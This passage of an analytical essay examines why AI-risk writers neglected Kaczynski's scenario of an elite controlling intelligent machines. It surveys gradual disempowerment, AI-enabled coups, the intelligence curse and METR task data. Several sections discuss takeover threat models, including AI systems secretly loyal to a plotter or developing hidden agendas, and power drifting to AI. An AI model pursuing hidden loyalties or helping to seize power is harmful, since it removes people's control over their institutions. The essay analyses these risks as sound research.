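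They were also sceptical of a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. Governments already have large debts, the fastest growth might not come until robots do, and a country that taxed its AI companies to support the public might fall behind one that didn't. But as in the earlier example of a general strike, cost would matter little in an economy as rich as they expected. The more serious weakness of a basic income is political, because recipients would still depend on whoever pays them.

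Drago and Laine imagined several outcomes for people without work. In the best, everyone lives in a society like a much richer and more unequal Norway, comfortable but unable to change anything beyond their own circle. In a worse one, a permanent aristocracy of AI trillionaires has almost unlimited power. In the worst, humanity dies out because money and power flow to AI instead of people. They also cited the economist Matthew Barnett's guess that there is a one in three chance that wages will fall below what a person needs to live on before 2045, and a two in three chance before 2125. All of these outcomes result from incentives, whereas FC made the public's fate depend on whether the elite was ruthless, humane or soft-hearted. Incentives are easier to study than temperament, but they don't fully determine how the public is treated, as the sultan of Oman and the president of Equatorial Guinea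 show.

As a remedy, they wanted technology that protects society against AI catastrophes, so that governments have less reason to put AI under central control. They also wanted AI in the hands of ordinary people, designed at first to make workers more useful and later to serve each individual user. Finally, they wanted stronger democratic institutions before the incentives change. The Future of Life Institute's interview *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025) covers the tension between centralised safety and wider access. It also covers tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers never write down, which may slow automation.

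AI that makes workers more useful could delay the loss of their leverage, which would help if people used the time to secure legal rights and a share of ownership. But competition would still favour companies that replaced their workers as soon as they could. Drago has since co-founded Workshop Labs, a company with a privacy-preserving approach to AI, which shows an unusual willingness to test part of the solution but also gives him a commercial interest in it.

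### Drift without an elite

Kulveit and colleagues shared much of this argument about incentives but doubted that people would end up in charge. They noted that economists usually discuss the danger of AI concentrating power in a small group of humans, and argued that much of the power might go to AI systems instead. Their account is therefore closer to paragraph 173 of the manifesto, which describes machine control, than to paragraph 174.

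They used "alignment" more broadly than most writers on AI, to describe how well an economy, a culture or a state gives people what they want. People influence these systems explicitly, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems can't work without them. About 60% of American national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumers account for roughly 70% of spending. A coffee company serves its customers well because they have money, and they have money mainly because somebody needs their work. If AI did the work, people would lose the wages that give the company a reason to serve them, even if every machine in the company did precisely what its managers asked.

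The same thing could happen in government. A state that taxed AI companies and used automated security forces would depend less on its citizens. Laws that AI systems draft and interpret may become too complicated for people to follow. Officials would adopt each system because it was cheaper, faster or better, and because rival states were doing the same. Citizens might go on voting for politicians who could no longer understand the advice they relied on.

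They extended the argument to culture, which Joy and Kaczynski had discussed mainly as something that people manipulate. A destructive ideology has always needed living believers to spread it, so one that killed all its followers would die with them. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat ideas could keep such an ideology going without followers. This is the most speculative part of their case, since people can still turn off a machine that spreads an idea they hate, but few people had considered that the need for living believers limits the harm an ideology can do.

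People might stay rich while their share of power shrinks, or AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy, as in Moravec's forecast, leaving them struggling to meet basic needs in a fast-growing economy. Kulveit and colleagues compared people in such an economy to cattle on an industrial farm, much as FC compared the shepherds' subjects to domestic animals, except that no one need be in charge. A human elite might benefit for some time, but it would face the same pressure to hand decisions to faster systems.

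*Gradual Disempowerment* also gives a reason why people who saw the danger might not stop, which paragraph 173 does not. Companies and countries that insisted on having humans make decisions would lose to those that didn't, much as the careful kingdoms do in *Anti-Tech Revolution*.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that society's checks and balances may not be enough, because influence runs in every direction and has no built-in preference for human welfare. The state can tax an economy that stops serving people, and the public can turn against an oppressive state, but companies can also use their money to shape the law and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. Relying on one system to correct another may also move the problem elsewhere. If AI takes most jobs and the government supports everyone from taxes on AI companies, incomes are safe, but people who used to pay for the government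 now depend on its payments, so it gains leverage over them while they lose theirs over it.

This reply shows that checks and balances could fail, but not that they probably would. Tobacco companies eventually lost many of their battles over advertising and smoking in public, though after millions of deaths. The public's chances of winning again would depend on organising before its votes and work stopped mattering. The failure would also have to be widespread, because a single democracy that kept control of its machines would give people elsewhere an example and perhaps an ally.

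*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that Kulveit and colleagues, like several other writers on gradual disempowerment, assume that technical progress continues without interruption while people lose power. An economic crisis, a war, a shortage of chips or a political backlash could break this assumption by stopping AI at a level where human work was still essential. The assumption has held up fairly well since early 2025, but the gradual disempowerment argument doesn't depend on uninterrupted progress. If development stopped for ten years and then resumed, the same incentives would return, and the delay would help only if people had used it to change their institutions.

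Kulveit and colleagues admitted that nobody had a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the drift. They proposed measuring how much influence people still have, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue to support human participation, improving democratic procedures, and developing AI delegates to represent individuals. They expected limits on AI to work only temporarily, because companies will try harder to evade rules that cost them more money, and countries that adopted limits alone might fall behind others. Their proposals also do less to stop a deliberate plot than those in the coups report. Auditing machines for hidden loyalties would make a coup less likely, but it wouldn't stop companies from replacing their workers.

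*Gradual Disempowerment* cites neither Joy nor Kaczynski. It cites Bostrom's 2002 paper, which had cited Joy, for a passage about the slow erosion of humanity's values rather than for Bostrom's warning about a small group in control of the first superintelligence. Drago and Laine mention neither man in the chapters that explain the problem, and neither appears in the summary of *AI-Enabled Coups*. The literature on coups, taxation and oil states gave these writers better evidence than either man had offered, so they had little need of the manifesto even where they reached similar conclusions.

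### Work and AI in late 2026

Paragraph 174 assumes machines that can do everything better than people. By October 2026 they could do much professional work, particularly in software, but not everything. Drago and Laine had relied on a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that the length of task AI could complete was doubling every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would take, and counts it as within a system's reach if the system succeeds half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that its tests were unreliable for tasks above 16 hours because the best systems had reached the limit of what the tests could measure.

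A system that succeeds half the time still needs someone to notice when it fails. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) described a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%. Work other than writing code was holding up releases, and as long as people do that work, they are not superfluous.

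The share of American firms telling the Census Bureau that they used AI rose from 18% to 22% in the eight months to July, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed in August 2026. These figures don't show how many workers AI has replaced, because a firm whose accountant drafts letters with a chatbot counts as a user just as much as one that has replaced its accountants.

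Drago and Laine predicted that pyramid replacement would begin with fewer jobs for beginners, and the evidence on young workers is the closest thing to a test of this. The August 2026 update to *Canaries*, a Stanford study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but it found no widespread displacement of workers. The gap fits the prediction, but it might have other causes, and Wu's findings on young workers, published in September, conflict with those of the Stanford group, so it is too early to say that entry-level jobs are disappearing.

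Even if we knew how AI would affect jobs, we would know little about who would hold power. A president with an automated army might be able to stage the coup that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar feared even in a country with full employment, and a country with mass unemployment might still have a parliament that taxed AI companies heavily and paid everyone well. Rising wages would not prove that people were safe either. In Kulveit and colleagues' simple model, wages grow while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over the last ones.

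More useful evidence would show whether officials can still refuse an order, how many people a government needs to run its police and armed forces, and who can change the instructions of the AI systems it uses. Kulveit and colleagues suggested tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, its role in courts and security forces, and whether democratic procedures still affect what governments do. They acknowledged that these are hard to measure, partly because nobody has an outside standard for how well a state serves its people.

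## Explanations for why later writers rarely used the scenario

Some later writers discussed Kaczynski's idea without citing him. In 2002 Bostrom described a small group in control of a superintelligence and credited neither Kaczynski nor Joy. Moen, by contrast, quoted paragraph 174 but hardly discussed the elite. A good explanation for the missing citations may therefore not explain why people who worried about AI wrote so much less about its owners than about the machines.

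It is fairly clear that later writers did write less about the scenario, although much of the evidence comes from people who want it to get more attention. The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, the introduction to a podcast interview, says that AI safety theorists historically worried about machines rising up against people or supplanting them. *Alignment is not all you need* criticizes discussions of AI risk for often missing the point that people will have no leverage once machines create all the wealth. *Extreme power concentration* calls its subject important and neglected, but admits uncertainty about how large the danger is.

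Paragraphs 173 and 174 provide a rough test of the explanations. Kaczynski wrote both, and most readers found both through Joy's essay, so anything that put people off either man should have put them off both paragraphs equally. Yet of the four authors since 2010 who quoted the passage on machines, only Moen quoted paragraph 174, which describes the elite. Ahuja, Yampolskiy and Crawford stopped before it. Four authors are too few to show much, since if each had chosen a paragraph by tossing a coin, at least three would have picked 173 about 31% of the time.

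### The cost of citing a murderer

People who warned about AI in the 2000s already had trouble getting others to listen, and Kaczynski had maimed a computer scientist. Quoting him might have lost them funding, jobs and the goodwill of the engineers they hoped to persuade. Kurzweil, Joy, Crawford and Moen did quote him, and all felt a need to justify it, as we would expect if quoting him carried these risks.

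Kaczynski's biographer Alston Chase quoted the law professor Michael Mello in The Atlantic's *Harvard and the Making of the Unabomber* (2000). Mello thought people wanted to believe Kaczynski was insane because the manifesto challenged the basic assumptions of nearly everyone involved in the case, and that they forgot about him once they had decided his ideas were mad. Chase himself took almost the opposite view. *One Lesson To Learn From Ted Kaczynski* (2023), by the sociologist Musa al-Gharbi, quotes him as saying that people ignored the manifesto "not because its ideas were too foreign, but because they were so familiar." Chase meant its complaints about culture and nature, which many educated people shared. His explanation fits paragraph 174 less well, since few people in 1995 worried about an elite with intelligent machines.

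Praising the manifesto didn't always ruin a career. *The Unabomber's Ethics* notes that the political scientist James Q. Wilson called the manifesto "a carefully reasoned, artfully written paper" in *The New York Times* in January 1998. Five years later, President Bush gave him the Presidential Medal of Freedom. But Wilson was already eminent, and a graduate student writing about superintelligence would have had more to lose.

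Citing Kaczynski has probably become riskier for a writer's reputation since then. Kiernan Christ, a researcher at Georgetown writing for Lawfare, found that the far right was claiming him as one of its own. After an attack in 2026, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reported that a man linked to the attack had apparently posted 34 messages on the Discord server of PauseAI, a campaign group, under the name "Butlerian Jihadist." PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. Anyone who campaigns against AI companies now has a strong reason to avoid being associated with the Unabomber, but these later events can't explain why writers left him out between 2000 and 2014.

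Kaczynski's reputation doesn't explain why people neglected the idea either. A writer who wanted a respectable authority for it could have cited Norbert Wiener, who feared in 1950 that a small group would use machines to control everyone else. If Kaczynski's name had been the only obstacle, more writers would have discussed elite control and credited somebody else. No writer on AI risk seems to have said publicly that they left Kaczynski out to protect a reputation. This is weak evidence, though, because people who avoid a source for that reason have little to gain by admitting it.

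### Joy's framing and his remedy

Joy quoted the passage and then turned to self-replication and dangerous individuals, so his readers may have remembered only those. Smith's summary for the Extropians' mailing list, for instance, left out the elite. A quarter of a century later, Amodei remembered the essay for its account of lone attackers. Other writers also came to treat Kaczynski mainly as an example of such an attacker. Moen's note on the growing threat from terrorists cites *Moral bioenhancement and agential risks* (2017), in which the philosopher P. Torres briefly discussed Kaczynski.

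Joy's framing made the elite easy to overlook, but it does not fully explain why later writers left it out. Crawford found the passage through Kevin Kelly's essay rather than Joy's, and still quoted only the part about dependence. Ahuja cited the manifesto as well as Joy and made the same choice. Brent Allsop, Kevin Kilty and Tihamer Toth-Fejel read the passage in Joy's essay, and all three picked out the elite in 2000.

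Events soon pushed readers in the same direction. A few weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, killing five people. After that, people had reason to worry about small groups with biological weapons whether or not they had read Joy. The replies from the spring and summer of 2000 are therefore the best evidence of his influence, and most of them ignored the elite.

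Hostility to relinquishment, Joy's remedy, doesn't explain why later writers kept some of his dangers and dropped the elite scenario. It may explain why the Extropians were rude about him. Smith warned the list that the article was "quite anti-extropian," and Max More's reply attacked relinquishment in its title. Some readers who loved technology may have been so hostile to relinquishment that they rejected everything Joy used to support it. But several influential readers rejected the remedy and kept the diagnosis. Yudkowsky thought the threats were more or less real, Bostrom used the essay in his work on extinction, and Amodei called its concerns prescient. Rejecting the whole diagnosis would also have meant rejecting runaway robots and engineered plagues, yet these remained central to writing on existential risk.

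### Whether anyone could control the machines

Kaczynski's scenario requires an elite that can control its machines. Many early writers on AI risk thought nobody knew how to control a superintelligence, so asking who would control it seemed premature.

The clearest testimony comes from Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a Slate Star Codex essay that the Future of Life Institute republished. Alexander was responding to the launch of OpenAI, whose co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, had told the journalist Steven Levy that they wanted many people to have AI, rather than a single entity a million times more powerful than any human. When Levy asked whether this would help a Dr. Evil, Altman replied that many AIs in the hands of mostly good people could stop him. So at least some of the people building AI worried that a few people would control it, and they gave this as a reason for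 founding the company.

Alexander thought they had their priorities wrong. If Dr. Evil used superintelligent AI, he wrote, the right response would be to "cry tears of joy and declare victory," because having anyone in control of the first superintelligence would be more than people had any right to expect. He worried more about a Dr. Amoral, who wouldn't test his system and would therefore finish before a careful rival. He thought publishing the research would help Dr. Amoral most. He compared it to an imaginary plan to prevent any nation from monopolising nuclear weapons by sending every household instructions for making a bomb from car parts. In his example, these bombs usually exploded on the workbench and destroyed half the world.

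He considered what would happen if a corporation secretly built an AI more powerful than the American government, and answered, "So Google takes over the world? Fine." He would have preferred constitutional government, but he thought this danger was far smaller than the probable destruction of the human race. He accepted that if AI improved slowly and was easy to control, people would have to worry about who controlled it. But he feared a *hard takeoff*, in which AI goes from the level of an animal to far beyond human intelligence in perhaps a few weeks, leaving no time to test it.

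Some of his reasons for discounting the elite were weaker than this one. He expected the government to break up any company that grew too powerful, but that wouldn't stop a president from seizing power. He also found it strange to worry that AI would make the rich richer, since software costs almost nothing to copy. But running the most capable AI requires expensive chips and electricity, so someone with a free copy of the program still couldn't match a company with a large data centre.

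Yudkowsky had reasoned similarly eleven years earlier in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which considers a machine that keeps people safe but takes away their liberty, an outcome close to life under Kaczynski's shepherds. He thought it improbable because most people foolish enough to give an AI such a goal would also get the engineering wrong. An AI trained on pictures of smiling people, for example, would fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces instead of forcing everyone to be happy. "Mostly, they're just gonna kill ya," he wrote of careless programmers. Although this is a good reason to worry less about well-meaning fools, it is less useful for dismissing a ruthless elite, whose members could be excellent engineers.

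A hypothetical example shows why the order of priorities made sense to people who shared these beliefs. Suppose a researcher thinks there is an 80% chance that the first superintelligence will escape control and kill everyone. If it doesn't, she thinks there is a 30% chance that an elite will use it to seize power, so the overall chance of elite rule is 6%. If she considers elite rule half as bad as extinction, preventing extinction will seem about 27 times as important as preventing elite rule. If she later lowers the chance of losing control to 20% and changes nothing else, the chance of elite rule will rise to 24%, and preventing extinction will seem less than twice as important.

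Interest in the elite should therefore have grown as people became more confident that AI would follow instructions, and it did. The detailed accounts of 2025 appeared after chatbots had made obedient AI familiar. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Tom Davidson for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, said their conversation would assume that the alignment problem had largely been solved. *Extreme power concentration* makes the same assumption and calls it "a tall ask." But by 2025 AI companies had also become rich and politically important, which would have drawn attention to their power even if researchers had been no more confident about control.

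Davidson (2025) also argued in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* that future AI systems would probably live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would. He called it a rough research note, and AI models' behavior today may not show how they would behave with unlimited power. But people who seize a country are probably less decent than a randomly chosen person, which strengthens his case that human takeover might be worse.

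The field's technical agenda also fits this explanation. *Mind the Gap!* (2025) traces much of it to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that set out five problems: preventing harmful side effects, stopping systems from gaming their goals, supervising work that people can't fully check, letting systems explore safely, and keeping them reliable in unfamiliar conditions. Solutions to all five would also serve a dictator. Dario Amodei, the paper's first author, wrote at length ten years later about a few people seizing power with AI, so a researcher can evidently work first on how to control AI and later on the danger of an elite controlling it.

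The difficulty of controlling intelligent machines was, however, only a reason to spend less time on elite control, not to ignore it. Writers could consider both problems at once. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that if an AI system could develop a hidden agenda by accident, a plotter could even more easily give it one on purpose. Anyone who feared secretly disobedient machines in 2005 therefore had a reason to fear machines secretly loyal to a plotter. A hard takeoff would also make a small group more powerful if the group could control its machine, as Bostrom saw in 2002.

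### The founders' outlook

The founders may also have feared rule by clever technologists less than other people did. Many were programmers, mathematicians or philosophers, and several came from a libertarian movement that distrusted governments far more than companies. They could imagine themselves or their friends building the first superintelligence, and they usually wrote about what would happen to "humanity" as though it were a single party.

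Critics have made a harsher version of this argument. *Whose Safety?* (2026) cites Timnit Gebru and Torres, who in 2024 traced the field through transhumanism, effective altruism (a movement to do as much good as possible with limited money and time) and related ideologies to the eugenics tradition. The Conversation's *What is AI alignment?* objects that treating alignment as a technical problem puts power in the wrong place. But a movement's origins don't show what any particular member believed, so the critics need evidence about members' choices.

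People who hope to give a dangerous technology to responsible people, including themselves, may find it harder to see the powerful as the danger. There is some evidence for this. Right after writing "Fine," Alexander asked whether Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, would be a better or worse ruler than existing ones. *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* argues that the AI safety community seeks power more than most advocacy groups do. Its members try to gain influence in governments and companies, shape the values of AI, and keep some research secret.

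The social structure of AI safety could have spread a few founders' priorities across the field. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied how the field's ideas passed through career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Drawing on their study, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns that members of a close-knit community that relies on trust and reputation may come to think alike. If newcomers learned which problems mattered from the same few websites, they could have neglected the scenario of elite control without deciding to.

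Yudkowsky's writing is the best evidence on the other side. He called AI programmers "ordinary shmucks" who didn't deserve a larger vote than anyone else. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he called keeping the programmers' favourite causes out of an AI "the first thing, the last thing, and the middle thing" he had to say about friendly AI. He also imagined a man called Dennis who thinks it fair that he should own the world. Yudkowsky replied that even a selfish person who couldn't put his own name in Dennis's place should tell the programmers to ignore such claims. This is sound advice to a programmer, but it would not stop one who thinks as Dennis does.

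Davidson's work also counts against a strong version of this explanation, because he works in Oxford, one of effective altruism's main centres, and 80,000 Hours belongs to the same movement. If their outlook made the subject unthinkable, people in these circles would not have written some of the most detailed accounts of it. A weaker version is still plausible, in which the founders knew about the danger but didn't feel it strongly, and so were easily persuaded that something else should come first.

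Kurzweil helps separate the effect of the founders' outlook from that of their belief that control was the harder problem. He shared much of their enthusiasm for technology but expected machines to adopt human values, and he too passed over the elite-control branch. That suggests that outlook mattered in its own right, but he is only one case. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) observes that extended study of society within AI safety had been limited to cases in which humanity's survival was at stake. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) likewise found that people often define the field mainly by catastrophic harm from future systems. An elite that leaves most people alive does not fit either focus well, but a field might concentrate on extinction because of its members' temperament, an argument like Alexander's, or both.

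### Better theories in other fields

Perhaps writers on AI risk did not need to develop the scenario, because economists and political theorists already studied why rulers share power. In 2000, the year of Joy's essay, Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that elites gave people the vote because they feared revolution. In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues set out selectorate theory, which holds that a ruler looks after the people whose support keeps him in office, so the number of supporters he needs largely determines how he governs.

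If a ruler has a billion dollars to spend and needs ten million supporters, he can give each of them only $100, so he will please them more by building hospitals. If he needs a thousand, he can give each a million dollars and ignore the hospitals. If machines replace most of his soldiers and officials and he needs only ten supporters, he can give each $100 million. *On selectorate theory and the narrowing window* applies selectorate theory in this way and predicts that AI will shrink the group a ruler needs and leave other people with less influence.

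Both theories existed soon after Joy's essay, and either would have given paragraph 174 a firmer basis than Kaczynski's adjectives. If early writers on AI risk had deliberately left the subject to specialists, they would probably have referred readers to this work, but there is little sign that they did. *On selectorate theory and the narrowing window* criticizes effective altruists for rarely addressing political economy, though they discuss extinction carefully. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia, and perhaps lost some of academia's strengths. So it seems more likely that they didn't know this literature well than that they trusted others to apply it to machines.

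A better explanation for the missing citations is that the writers who took up the idea in 2025 could cite research on coups and oil states instead of the manifesto.

### A passage with little to build on

Kaczynski gave no probability for elite control, described no route by which an elite would acquire the machines, and proposed nothing to prevent it except destroying industry. Al-Gharbi found this vagueness throughout Kaczynski's writing. Kaczynski blamed "the System" for nearly everything and avoided examining how people might reform specific institutions. He therefore offered little that researchers could test or governments could turn into law.

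A later writer had to add a lot to the scenario, as Davidson's interview with 80,000 Hours shows. He explained that the most capable AI costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop but little to supply to each extra customer, which favours a few large companies. If one of them automated its own research first, its lead might grow quickly. It could then replace hundreds of researchers with obedient machines, leaving one person to decide what values the next system should have. If the head of the company secretly used 1% of its computing power to plan a takeover, he might have the equivalent of a million capable people working on it. Davidson's estimate depends on AI that doesn't exist yet, but people can dispute its assumptions and audit how a company uses its computers.

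The scenario's lack of detail could also explain why later writers preferred paragraph 173, where Kaczynski described the drift into dependence on machines step by step. In paragraph 174 he described what different elites might do but hardly explained how they would come to be in charge. The earlier paragraph is therefore more useful to a writer who wants to explain a danger in one quotation.

But an idea stated with little detail can still start a large literature. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion." Later writers repeatedly quoted his short paragraph on this and supplied the details themselves. They could have done the same for paragraph 174 if they had thought the danger urgent, so its lack of detail better explains why they didn't cite Kaczynski than why they didn't develop his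 idea.

### Ranking the explanations

The table rates how well the evidence supports each explanation, with the better-supported ones for neglect of the idea at the top.

| Explanation | Neglect of the idea | Neglect of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling the machines seemed the more urgent problem | Strong | Weak |
| The founders' outlook made the elite seem less alarming | Moderate | Weak |
| Joy turned readers towards lone attackers | Weak to moderate | Moderate |
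| Other fields already had the subject | Weak | Moderate |
| The passage was too thin | Weak | Moderate to strong |
| Citing a murderer was costly | Weak | Moderate |
| Readers rejected Joy's remedy | Weak | Weak |

The explanation that writers gave priority to control as the urgent problem comes first because Alexander and Yudkowsky gave it as their own reason in print at the time, and no other explanation has such direct testimony. It is hard to separate from the explanation based on the founders' outlook, since the people who thought control was the urgent problem were mostly the founders themselves. A historian could begin to separate the two by comparing the founders with researchers who also feared losing control but came from politics or law.

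The reasons for not citing the text are even harder to tell apart. A bibliography can't show whether an author omitted Kaczynski because he is a murderer, because Wiener or a study of coups was more useful, or because the author had forgotten the passage. Drafts and letters might settle some cases, and Bostrom, who discussed these dangers with Joy before publishing his 2002 paper, would be a good person to ask. An experiment could also help by showing researchers paragraph 174 under either Kaczynski's name or Wiener's. If those who saw Wiener's name were much more willing to cite it, that would be stronger evidence that Kaczynski's reputation discourages citation than the published record can provide.
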